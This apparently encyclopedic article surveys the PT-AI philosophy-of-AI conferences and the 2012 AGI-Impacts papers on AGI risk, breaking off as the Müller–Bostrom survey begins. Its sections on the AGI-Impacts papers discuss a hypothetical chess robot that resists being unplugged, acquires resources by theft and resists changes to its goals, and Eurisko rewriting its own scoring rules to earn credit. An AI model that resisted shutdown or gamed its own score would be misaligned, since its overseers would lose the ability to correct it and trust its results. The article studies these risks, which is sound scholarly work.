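# The Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) Conferences and Their Work on AI Risk

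## The conference series from Thessaloniki in 2011 to Amsterdam in 2025

Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) is a series of conferences on the nature, limits and ethics of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller founded it in 2011, when he was a professor at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki and a research fellow at Oxford, and he has organised or co-organised every edition. The conference has been held six times, always in Europe, and has been called Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (PhAI) since 2023. Most of its papers deal with minds, computation and the ethics of AI systems, though a minority deal with the danger that far more capable AI could pose to humanity. Müller also co-organised AGI-Impacts, a separate 2012 conference in Oxford on the risks of general AI. He and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on the future of AI,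 and Müller presented the survey at the 2013 edition of PT-AI.

In writing on that danger, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the range of tasks humans can, rather than one narrow task. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

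### The agenda of 2011

Müller started the series because he thought the field had no settled agenda. PT-AI announced the first meeting with the remark that "the agenda for the forthcoming years is in the air". Theorists had spent decades on whether machines could think or do some particular thing, while working AI systems had spread through everyday life. Yet many people in the field sensed that classical AI was "inherently limited" and needed replacing or supplementing. The announcement listed neural networks, statistical methods, robotics, dynamical systems, insights from biology and about half a dozen other candidates to do so. The length of the list suggests that the field had not agreed on a successor. The organisers wanted philosophers and AI researchers to work one out together, and insisted that the effort "must centrally involve AI researchers".

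The classical view they had in mind was computationalism. Müller (2016), in *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, defines it as the thesis that cognition is a computational process over symbolic representations. He borrows a formula from the philosopher Paul Churchland to show what this amounts to. A creature receives some sensory input while it is in some internal state. It then makes a movement and passes into a new state. What thinking creatures have in common, on this view, is that they all compute the same abstract function, or some part of it:

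(sensory input, prior state) → (motor output, subsequent state)

The formula does not require neurons or flesh, so a computer could in principle compute the same function. Under the resulting division of labour, cognitive scientists would discover how humans and other animals compute it, and AI engineers would build machines to test and apply their hypotheses. The typical machine had a central controller that sensed the world, modelled it, planned and acted, often choosing its actions with a utility function, which scores outcomes.

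Embodied cognition is the main rival to the classical view that intelligence comes from a central controller manipulating symbols. Its supporters hold that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in an environment. A springy leg, for instance, can absorb a bump that a controller would otherwise have to detect and correct. Some, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reject internal representation altogether. In *Introduction*, Müller (2012) listed the classical assumptions under attack: that computation is digital, that cognition requires representation, that body and action are inessential, and that it makes no difference whether an agent is alive. He left open whether researchers should drop the classical view, supplement it or defend it against what he called "modish criticism".

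Two weeks after the Thessaloniki meeting, Müller (2011), in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October*, sorted the participants into two camps. The cognitive-science camp asks which mental properties intelligence requires and whether an artificial system could have them, and it sees AI and cognitive science as inseparable. The engineering camp asks how to get more intelligent behaviour out of machines without aiming at mental properties, and it sees the two disciplines as only loosely connected. Much of the discussion in Thessaloniki belonged to the cognitive-science camp, especially on what should follow symbol manipulation. Müller placed Bostrom's talk on the consequences of machine superintelligence in the engineering camp, which he observed dominates technical AI meetings.

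He illustrated this with two fallacies from the opening and closing keynotes. Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI for some forty years, warned of the "first step fallacy", in which AI researchers conclude from a successful first step that all the remaining steps are straight ahead and feasible. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, warned of a "last step fallacy" in computer ethics, in which people conclude that nobody should take the first step towards an ethics for robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist.

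Dreyfus and Moor can both be right, since Dreyfus objects to inferring eventual success from early progress and Moor objects to refusing to start because the outcome is uncertain. The two fallacies match the two camps only loosely, because Moor was talking about ethics and not about intelligence. Müller himself qualified the comparison with a "perhaps", placed the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer in both camps, and conceded that organisers "see little of their own conferences". The fallacies are more useful for testing arguments about AI risk. Someone who expects superintelligence simply because current systems keep improving commits the fallacy Dreyfus described, while refusing to think about it because it may never arrive is a version of the one Moor described.

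### The six editions

In the table, "talks" excludes keynotes. SAPERE (Studies in Applied Philosophy, Epistemology and Rational Ethics) and Synthese Library are Springer book series.

| Edition | Main speakers | Submissions and acceptances | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki, 3–4 October 2011 | Hubert Dreyfus, James Moor, Rolf Pfeifer | Submissions not known; 52 speakers | *Minds and Machines* 22/2 (2012); SAPERE 5 (2013) |
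| Oxford, 21–22 September 2013 | Stuart Russell, Daniel Dennett, Luciano Floridi, Murray Shanahan | 103 submissions; 34 talks (33%) | Synthese Library 376 (2016) |
| Leeds, 4–5 November 2017 | Thomas Metzinger, Susan Schneider, José Hernández-Orallo, Peter Millican | 77 submissions; 28 talks (36%), 18 posters | SAPERE 44 (2018) |
| Gothenburg and online, 27–28 September 2021 | Virginia Dignum, Michael Levin, David Papineau, Shannon Vallor | 60 submissions; 25 talks (42%) | SAPERE 63 (2022) |
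| Erlangen, 15–16 December 2023 | Sven Nyholm, Marta Halina, Herman Cappelen, Joanna Bryson | 181 submissions; 18% accepted; 29 talks, 19 posters | Synthese Library 533 (2026) |
| Amsterdam, 23–24 October 2025 | Markus Kneer, Mona Simion, Emily Sullivan | Submissions not known; 28 talks, 23 posters | Journal *Philosophy of AI* |

The conferences were unevenly spaced. In the editorial note to the Leeds proceedings, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, Müller (2018) looked forward to a meeting in 2019, but it did not take place, and the pandemic then delayed the fourth conference until 2021. It was a hybrid event with no fee and a live stream for people who took part entirely online.

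The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* page gives Erlangen's acceptance rate as "(only) 18%". *「第 5回『AIの哲学』会議」参加報告* (清水 and 宮原, 2024), a report by Hayate Shimizu and Katsunori Miyahara of Hokkaido University, who gave a talk at the meeting, recalls that Müller regretted the figure in his opening remarks and blamed the size of the venue and the schedule. The other editions fit this account. From 2013 on, every programme had between 25 and 34 talks, whether the conference received 60 submissions or 181. Because the number of slots was nearly fixed, the acceptance rate mostly reflects the number of submissions, and a low rate is not direct evidence of higher standards or better papers.

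The numbers are an imperfect measure even of demand. Submissions tripled between Gothenburg and Erlangen, but the pandemic had shrunk the Gothenburg meeting, and the increase since Oxford in 2013 is about three quarters. The submission requirements have also changed. Müller (2013), in *CFP*, asked for abstracts of 600 to 1,000 words, while the Amsterdam call in PhilEvents' *Biannual Conference on the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* was for papers of 3,000 to 4,000 words. An acceptance rate of 18% on 181 submissions gives about 33 papers, a few more than the 29 talks on the Erlangen programme, presumably because some accepted speakers dropped out. Counting the posters as acceptances raises the rate to about 27%.

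### From embodiment to language models

The proceedings give a rough measure of the conferences' shift toward ethics. Müller (2016) divided the Oxford volume, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, into five parts. Of its 32 chapters after the introduction, 4 are under ethics, 6 under computing and 6 under embodied cognition. In the Leeds volume, 9 of 32 papers are under ethics and law, and embodiment no longer has its own part. In the Gothenburg volume, 10 of 18 papers are under ethics. The ethics category is loose, though. In the Gothenburg volume it includes a paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, and in the Oxford volume it includes the Müller–Bostrom survey.

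After the Leeds conference, Müller also reported a significant increase in ethics, more work on machine learning and "perhaps less on embodiment or computation". His earlier explanation was that AI had improved through faster computers, larger data sets, better algorithms and a focus on narrower problems, without any great new insight into minds, while cognitive science had become more empirical and was developing separately. The partnership between the two fields, which had made philosophers useful to both, was weakening just as the social effects of AI became harder to ignore. Müller distinguished "small ethics", which covers matters like surveillance, jobs and weapons, from "big ethics", which concerns very large effects on humankind.

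At Erlangen, however, 清水 and 宮原 found that papers on AI ethics were, if anything, in the minority. They noticed in particular the theoretical work that used the tools of philosophy of science, language and mind. Much of it was about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. In Gothenburg in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the London philosopher David Papineau had given the closing keynote, which PT-AI's *Conference Programme* lists as "A Philosopher's Reactions to GPT-3". Two years later Herman Cappelen gave a keynote on whether anyone should trust ChatGPT's statements about itself. According to 清水 and 宮原, he argued that there is no fundamental difference between a language model's reports about itself and a human's.

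By the Amsterdam conference, large language models (LLMs) were the most visible single topic: 11 of the 28 abstracts in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025) mention LLMs or ChatGPT by name. Discussion of these models revived the embodiment dispute of 2011. Ayoob Shahmoradi argued that thinking about something requires the ability to represent it, and that it is unclear how anyone could acquire that ability without some connection to the thing, which the senses help to supply. He concluded that if a system like ChatGPT has no senses, no one should take seriously the claim that it has beliefs. Speaking the same day, Eliot Du Sordet attributed the models' trouble with reasoning and generalisation at least partly to the way people use language, and therefore to the text the models learn from, rather than to the lack of a human-like body.

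The two positions answer different questions. Du Sordet explains why the models make mistakes, while Shahmoradi denies that they think at all, a claim he could also make about a model that made no mistakes. A third talk, by Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon, was more empirical. They considered the view that to have a belief is to have an internal representation with the right content. They then examined probing studies, in which researchers try to read information out of a model's internal activity, and intervention studies, in which researchers alter that activity and watch what the model does. They argued that researchers have not found such representations in current models with either method, but allowed that later research might. New evidence could therefore overturn their position more easily than the other two.

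Catastrophic risk has been a minor but recurring topic. Of the 30 papers in the 2011 proceedings listed in dblp's *1st PT-AI 2011*, 3 are plainly about it: one by Stuart Armstrong on "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and two by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Leeds had a paper on friendly superintelligence. In Gothenburg, Olle Häggström spoke on AGI and Yampolskiy on scepticism about AI risk. PT-AI's *Programme* lists a poster at Erlangen on why now is not the right time to prioritise existential risk from AI. None of the Amsterdam abstracts is about superintelligence or extinction, although Markus Kneer's keynote dealt with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values.

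The Amsterdam programme is weak evidence that philosophers had lost interest in AI risk by 2025. Programmes this small depend heavily on who submitted, whom the reviewers preferred and which keynote speakers were free. The call in PhilEvents named John Danaher and Keith Frankish as keynote speakers, but neither is on the final programme. The first volume of the society's own journal, also from 2025, opens with a long exchange about human extinction.

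The series originally aimed at a joint agenda with AI researchers, but at the level of invited speakers that agenda seems to have faded. In 2011 several AI associations, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave the conference their academic sponsorship. PT-AI lists Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Jean-Christophe Baillie of Aldebaran Robotics among the invited speakers for Oxford. In Amsterdam, all three keynote speakers were philosophers. Some contributors would like to restore the earlier collaboration. Iwan Williams, Anders Søgaard and seven co-authors argued in Amsterdam that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal workings inside neural networks, needs philosophers as continuing partners.

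### Proceedings, EUCog and the new society

Five of the invited papers from Thessaloniki appeared in issue 22/2 of the journal *Minds and Machines* (May 2012), and the other 30 papers make up SAPERE 5. In the journal, Oron Shagrir asks which physical systems carry out a computation sufficient for cognition. Antoni Gomila and two co-authors set out the conditions for a mind to be systematic, and J. Kevin O'Regan presents a theory of conscious feeling based on the senses and movement. Dreyfus develops the first step fallacy, and Bostrom writes on how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals. The Oxford volume has 33 chapters, and Müller submitted it to the publisher more than a year and a half after the conference. Springer numbers it 376 in the Synthese Library, although the conference website has 377. SAPERE 44 followed for Leeds and SAPERE 63 for Gothenburg.

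The Erlangen papers appeared in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2026), Synthese Library 533. PAIR, Müller's research centre in Erlangen, also lists Aliya Dewey, Leonard Dung and Guido Löhr as editors. According to the PT-AI organisers, readers had downloaded papers from the earlier conferences more than 350,000 times by 2021. Downloads are weak evidence of influence, but that is a lot for a specialist series.

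In its early years the series relied on EUCog, a European network of researchers on artificial cognitive systems, meaning machines that perceive, learn and act with some autonomy. The network, which Müller coordinated, sponsored the Thessaloniki meeting and co-sponsored Oxford in 2013. It had nearly 1,000 members and €3.9 million in European Commission funding over 2009–2014, according to an author's note on the website of the bookseller Abbey's. Its purpose was close to that of PT-AI. According to the project description in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the field suffers from fragmentation and "the lack of a clear agenda". The network later became the European Association for Cognitive Systems, which Müller chaired, according to *Cognitive Robot Architectures* (Chrisley, Müller and colleagues, 2017). Müller was therefore running both a large engineering network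 and a philosophy conference, which probably helps to explain why robotics and embodiment were so prominent in the first two editions.

At Erlangen in 2023, Müller, Löhr and Carlos Zednik launched the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, which now runs the conference, and a free open-access journal, *Philosophy of AI*. Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”*, writes that philosophy of AI "is no longer a niche topic" and that the journal should give it "a clear disciplinary home". He points to new professorships, research centres and degree programmes, which are better evidence of growth than a conference's acceptance rate. The journal is due to publish the papers from Amsterdam, so the 2025 conference will be the first without a Springer volume.

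The organisers had told the Erlangen audience that the next meeting would be in Amsterdam. As of July 2026, the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's page for the *6th Conference on “Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence” (PhAI 2025)* listed no seventh edition. The conference has met every two years since Gothenburg, so the next would be in 2027 if that schedule holds.

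## Theoretical papers on AGI risk from the 2012 Oxford conference

The conference on Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts) took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised it, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at the university, hosted it. It was paired with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers who want to build general AI. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that most of the roughly 150 people at AGI-12 also attended AGI-Impacts, so the speakers addressed many of the people whose plans worried them. The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. The keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who talked about trust, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

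Nine of these 13 talks became papers in *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* with an editorial by Müller. CRC Press turned the issue into a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and added chapters by Daniel Dewey and J. Mark Bishop. By June 2015, Omohundro's article had received 17,559 views on the journal's website, more than four-fifths of the total for the nine papers, while Ben Goertzel's had received 52.

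Two of the nine papers are about forecasting. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh test famous predictions about AI, and Ted Goertzel argues that progress in narrow AI will increasingly depend on work towards general AI. Omohundro, Roman Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, and Alexey Potapov with Sergey Rodionov analyse an agent that scores possible outcomes and acts to get a high score.

### The chess robot and the off switch

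Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any action that prevents the unplugging raises its expected score. Suppose it expects 1,000 more wins if it keeps running, and estimates a 10% chance that someone will unplug it. Preventing this adds 100 expected wins, so the robot will do it if the effort means giving up fewer than 100 wins. The utility function has no penalty for harming the person who tries to unplug the robot.

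The chess robot could also use money for chess books and tutors, and computing power for deeper search, so robbing banks and breaking into computers may raise its score. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives" because agents with very different final goals would share them, and he sorts them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. The robot would also resist changes to its utility function, such as an attempt to make it value checkers too, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

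Why would anyone build a machine like this? Omohundro answers with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The designers have to trade the expected harm against the expected cost, and economists have shown that a utility function can represent any consistent set of such trade-offs. A rational system then picks the action that leads to the highest expected utility:

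best action = the action that maximises Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N)

Here S₁ to S_N are what the system senses at each of N time steps, A₁ to A_N are its actions, U is the utility of a whole sequence of sensations, and P is the probability of that sequence given the actions. The sum runs over the possible futures. Computing it directly takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N computational steps, where S and A are now the numbers of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and ten time steps, that is 10²¹ computational steps. Real systems must therefore approximate, but Omohundro expects sufficiently powerful approximations to have the same drives.

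Omohundro has defended his argument about basic AI drives for years. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends, though some audience members had stood up and screamed at him over it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves its programmers defined, so more computing power cannot make it pursue that goal by other means. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that contains plugs, banks and people, and it has the means to affect them.

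The drives therefore depend on what the agent can represent and do, and on how far into the future its score counts results. A robot scored only on the current game would have much less reason to rob a bank than one scored on every future win. Omohundro also acknowledges that a design may explicitly contradict a drive. His argument is strongest as a warning about simple goals, but it gives little guidance on how often designers would leave important terms out of the score.

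Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, proposes that engineers first build limited systems and prove mathematically that they are safe. The strategy is named after the wooden frames on which builders once assembled stone arches. The early constraints would be modest: each system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions, and improve itself only in ways that keep these constraints in place. Engineers would then use these systems to model human values and construct safety proofs for more powerful successors, repeating the process with each generation.

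Omohundro acknowledges that a proof is only as good as its model of the machine, and that a system with a reason to break its constraints would look for places where the model is wrong. He cites a demonstration in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another on the same computer through the shared instruction cache, which the formal separation between them had left out. He therefore wants both an external proof and a utility function that gives the system no reason to fight its constraints. The first stages look feasible because engineers can precisely specify constraints such as "runs only on this hardware." The later stages are harder because they require stating human values precisely enough to prove anything about them. The strategy leaves this to the early systems and does not explain how people would check the result.

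### When the agent corrupts its own score

Omohundro's robot seeks to win real games. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) asks what stops such a machine from raising its recorded number of wins without winning. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centre of their brains until they died.

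Yampolskiy's two machine examples both came from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko once changed its judging rules so that "making no errors at all" counted as much as making discoveries. It then did nothing for the rest of the night, which fully met the new goal. Another time, Eurisko created a rule that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it got credit for their success.

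Lenat's fix was to put the scoring code where Eurisko could not modify it. Yampolskiy thinks this will work for systems below human level, but that a superintelligence could break the protection or manipulate the people who control it. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" adjusts the score so that the agent gains nothing from changing its goals, but Yampolskiy says the agent could get around this by acting indirectly or through third parties. Competition might eliminate machines that wirehead, but not if one superintelligence has no competitors. Other researchers would have the agent learn its utility function from experience, but it may learn the wrong goals. Another proposal is to tie the function to states of the world instead of to a reward signal, but Yampolskiy finds it unclear how to do this.

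Several researchers, including Omohundro, were more optimistic. They argued that a capable agent judges any change to itself by its present goals. If the chess robot considers a version of itself that just adds to the win counter, it foresees that this version will win fewer games and rejects the change. Everitt and colleagues (2016) later stated the exact condition in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*: the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates them with its current utility function.

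Yampolskiy replies that the word "anticipates" assumes too much, because no agent can predict the consequences of a change perfectly. An agent that judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy would still get one decision in 100 wrong. Since a superintelligence would make trillions of decisions a second, it would "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent, since the chance of making 500 such decisions without an error is then below 1%. But Yampolskiy treats trillions of decisions as trillions of decisions about self-modification, which might be rare. Some of the errors would be refusals of acceptable changes, and others would be harmless or reversible. An agent that knew its own error rate could also check a change many times, or leave its utility function alone. The argument still supports a useful requirement, that the risk of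 an irreversible error per change must fall roughly in proportion as the number of changes rises. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity, and his argument supports that better than it supports immediate failure.

An agent that never tampers with its score can still go wrong by taking an order literally. For example, killing everyone satisfies an order to make all people happy, since no unhappy people remain. Yampolskiy suggests giving orders in a new, unambiguous language. He also observes that people have more chances to make a critical mistake when orders are longer and more formal, so he ultimately hopes for machines with human common sense.

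### GOLEM and goals that survive rewriting

Ben Goertzel, who works on the OpenCog project to build general AI, tried to design a system in which current goals govern every rewrite. He called it GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the design:

- The Operating Program controls what the system does at a given time.
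- The Searcher looks for better programs.
- The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran a candidate program, and the GoalEvaluator judges that outcome against the system's goals.
- The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest estimated probability of achieving the goals.
- The Tester checks candidate Predictors against the past, using records in the Historical Repository.

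The system can rewrite its Operating Program, its Searcher, its Predictor and the manager of its memory. OpenCog would supply only the first versions of these components, so little of the original AI might remain after many rounds of rewriting. The Metaprogram, the Tester, the GoalEvaluator and the structure of the Historical Repository can stay fixed. Goertzel hopes the result will be "steadfastness", meaning that the system keeps its initial goals while radically improving in general intelligence, and he sketches a formal argument for this.

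That argument holds only if several conditions are met. The GoalEvaluator must express good goals from the start and stay fixed, though Goertzel also lists it among the programs for which the Metaprogram may seek replacements. The Operating Program must be unable to alter the fixed parts from outside, for example by persuading a technician. The Predictor must be right about programs unlike any the system has run before.

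The last condition looks like the weakest point, because the Tester rewards Predictors for explaining the past, while the dangerous decision is whether to install a successor much more capable than anything in the records. A Predictor could have a perfect track record and still be wrong about such a successor. A fixed GoalEvaluator adds another problem, which Yampolskiy lists as an "ontological crisis". If the system comes to describe the world in new concepts, a goal written in the old ones may no longer apply to anything.

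Goertzel has moved away from rigid goals. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on OpenCog's successor, allows for either version of GOLEM but describes the more interesting version as the one whose top-level goals change with experience, usually much more slowly than the rest of the system. It quotes Goertzel's view, which he calls an intuition, that such a system would more probably drift towards compassion than towards megalomania. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel looks for "metagoals", goals about how goals may change, that would either keep a system's goals stable or moderate their evolution.

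Engineers have since built systems that choose changes to themselves based on results. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) contrasts two designs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 produces modified versions of a coding agent, archives them, and judges them by their benchmark scores. GOLEM is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine because it relies on a record of past success rather than proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around its language models, which stay frozen, and measures success by coding scores. It is therefore much better evidence that this kind of search can improve a system than that a system's values would survive the process.

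### An infant agent that learns from mature ones

GOLEM protects goals that someone has already written down. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can write down safe ones in advance, and want the agent to learn them. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In simplified form, AIXI takes the first step of the plan p that maximises

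Σ 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q)

Each q is a computer program that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, so each is one hypothesis about the world. l(q) is the program's length in bits, and V(p, q) is the total future reward if the agent follows plan p in world q. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, and a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Nobody can build AIXI because, as Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions*, it assumes infinite computing power and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Theorists use AIXI because a flaw in an ideal agent cannot be blamed on a lack of intelligence.

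AIXI is flawed because it values reward itself, so it will seize the channel that delivers its reward, or force people to send high rewards, if it can. Potapov and Rodionov conclude that "rewards should not be valuable themselves" and that the agent should instead use them early on to learn which states of the world are good, and then pursue those states.

However, AIXI's hypotheses are whole programs, with no separate states that could be assigned values. Potapov and Rodionov therefore split the world model into a general representation and short descriptions of particular stretches of experience, chosen to make the total length as small as possible. These descriptions serve as the states. During an early period, people give rewards and the agent learns the value of each state. Those values then become fixed. As the agent forms more abstract concepts, it learns their values from the earlier,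 simpler ones. Potapov and Rodionov compare this to parents teaching a child by appealing to what the child already cares about.

They tested the idea in small simulated worlds with ten levels of five states each. Every move earned the agent a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, comparable to bodily pleasure. One move was dangerous, and only a separate "social" reward of −100 marked it as such. After training, the experimenters changed all the somatic rewards. One agent continued to receive social rewards, another lost them, and a third lost them but kept the values it had learned. The table gives the percentage of bad states for each.

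| Simulated world | Social rewards continue | Social rewards stop | Rewards stop, learned values kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| Random outcomes | 9.2 | 78.4 | 8.9 |
| Random outcomes, regular layout | 3.1 | 60.0 | 2.1 |

The third agent did about as well as the one that still had a teacher. But the dangerous move was the same one it had encountered in training, and the agent had no way to tamper with its rewards. The experiment shows that learned values can persist after the teaching ends, which the paper describes as an expected result. It does not test the problem behind the paper's rejection of AIXI's use of reward.

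In their second proposal, which needs no teacher, an "infant" agent infers the values of "mature" agents, such as humans, by watching what happens around it. To detect another agent, it compares two explanations of its history, one with a second agent and one without. The explanation with a second agent takes longer to state, but in the simulations it became the shorter overall once the history was long enough. To infer what the other agent wants, the infant repeats an action in a given state and counts how often that state recurs. If the other agent keeps returning to that state, it presumably likes the result of the action. An infant that acted on these estimates earned the other agent almost as much reward as one that received the other agent's rewards directly.

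This approach produces a safe AGI only if the mature agents have good values and act on them competently. The paper assumes "perfect value systems", which most real agents lack. It leaves open how to combine the values of agents who disagree, and what should count as an agent. It also states that the approach cannot be proven safe theoretically, and argues that an infant is safe in the meantime because it understands too little to form dangerous plans. The infant remains safe only if its values mature at least as fast as its abilities. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops a related idea in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function, and adds a constraint on the agent's actions that removes the incentive to wirehead.

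### Moral reasoning, emulated brains and fast takeoff

Three other papers in the issue deal with ethics more directly. Miles Brundage examines machine ethics, which tries to build moral principles or moral learning into machines, and finds that it has serious limits rooted in the nature of ethics. András Kornai is more hopeful, adapting an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth to argue that any agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily come to understand what is moral. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, by Hooker and Kim, defends a similar position. Even if Kornai is right, someone would still have to show that an agent that understands morality will act on it. Anders Sandberg considers AI made by copying a brain into software, and asks whether an emulation of a laboratory animal could suffer and would have rights.

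In one of the two chapters added in 2016, Dewey examines strategies against a fast takeoff, in which AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence too quickly for people to respond. In the other, Bishop sees no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. He would rather people dealt with dangers he considers certain, such as military uses. According to Müller's summary, Bishop thinks machines will never reach superintelligence because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight.

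Bishop's argument makes two claims, that machines lack feeling and understanding and that high ability requires them. The second claim matters more in light of Omohundro's chess robot, which needs a model of the world, a score and a way of searching for plans, but does not have to feel or understand anything for the argument to work. If machines can plan well without understanding, they may be dangerous even if Bishop is right about their minds. Each demanding task that a machine performs makes his second claim harder to defend, unless he grants that the machine understands. The danger Dewey describes depends on speed, so his argument also needs evidence about speed, which the possibility of superintelligence does not provide.

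### Arguments without a system to test

When these papers appeared, nobody had an AGI to experiment on, so their arguments start from definitions. Such arguments can establish conditional claims that no experiment could overturn. For example, if an agent maximises its wins over a long future, knows about its off switch and can disable it with little effort, then disabling it is the better move. An experiment can show whether a given machine is such an agent, for instance by keeping the task the same, varying only whether a shutdown lowers the machine's score, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

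Theory is also better at finding flaws in safety proposals than at proving that they work. Yampolskiy needs only one way around a hidden reward function to show that hiding it is not enough. Proving a design safe requires ruling out every way around it, including those nobody has thought of, and this can be done only within a model of the machine. The papers also do not establish probabilities, and Yampolskiy's 99% figure is a supposition.

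In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel complains that informal arguments make preserving values under self-improvement look nearly automatic or nearly impossible, depending on who is arguing. Both sides may be reasoning correctly about different agents. The optimists assume an agent that foresees the effects of its changes to itself, while Yampolskiy assumes one that sometimes misjudges them. Which assumption better fits a real system depends on how often the system makes such errors, and on whether that rate falls quickly enough as the system becomes more capable and the changes larger.

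## Forecasts of AI: famous predictions and the Müller–Bostrom survey

The theoretical papers from Oxford deal with how a general AI might behave, and leave open when anyone will build one. In the same journal issue, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine the record of people who tried to foresee such things. They sort predictions into dates, conditional scenarios, plans, and claims about obstacles. They then ask what supports each one: a causal model, an extrapolated trend, an analogy, a philosophical argument or just somebody's judgement. Digging out the hidden assumptions usually leaves a weaker prediction that someone could test. They try this on five cases:

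- In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. They were the best experts available, and they were badly wrong.
- Dreyfus, an outsider, rightly foresaw in 1965 that the optimism would fade, but overreached in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.
- John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Searle made no forecast, but his intuitions imply that AI built on labelled symbols would fail, which proved correct.
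- Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 what computers would do by 2009. Nine volunteers rated the predictions, and 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", an impressive score for such specific claims. A tally that Kurzweil commissioned had 102 right out of 108.
- Omohundro gives good reason to think that an AI could develop his drives. That it very probably would needs further assumptions.

Experts judge well when they get quick feedback, but nobody who predicts when AGI will arrive gets any. Armstrong and his co-authors used a database of 95 dated predictions made from 1950 onwards. Over a third of them said AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' dates varied as much as everyone else's.

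### The questionnaire of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom knew about this record and still wanted to find out what experts believed. Bostrom had already tried on a small scale. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled a conference at the Future of Humanity Institute and got 35 responses, a rate of about 41%. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of a self-selected group. They also asked about IBM's Watson a month before it beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, and the median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance of winning.

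Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled more people from more varied backgrounds. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because established ones like "artificial general intelligence" would have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp. There were four main questions:

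1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI?
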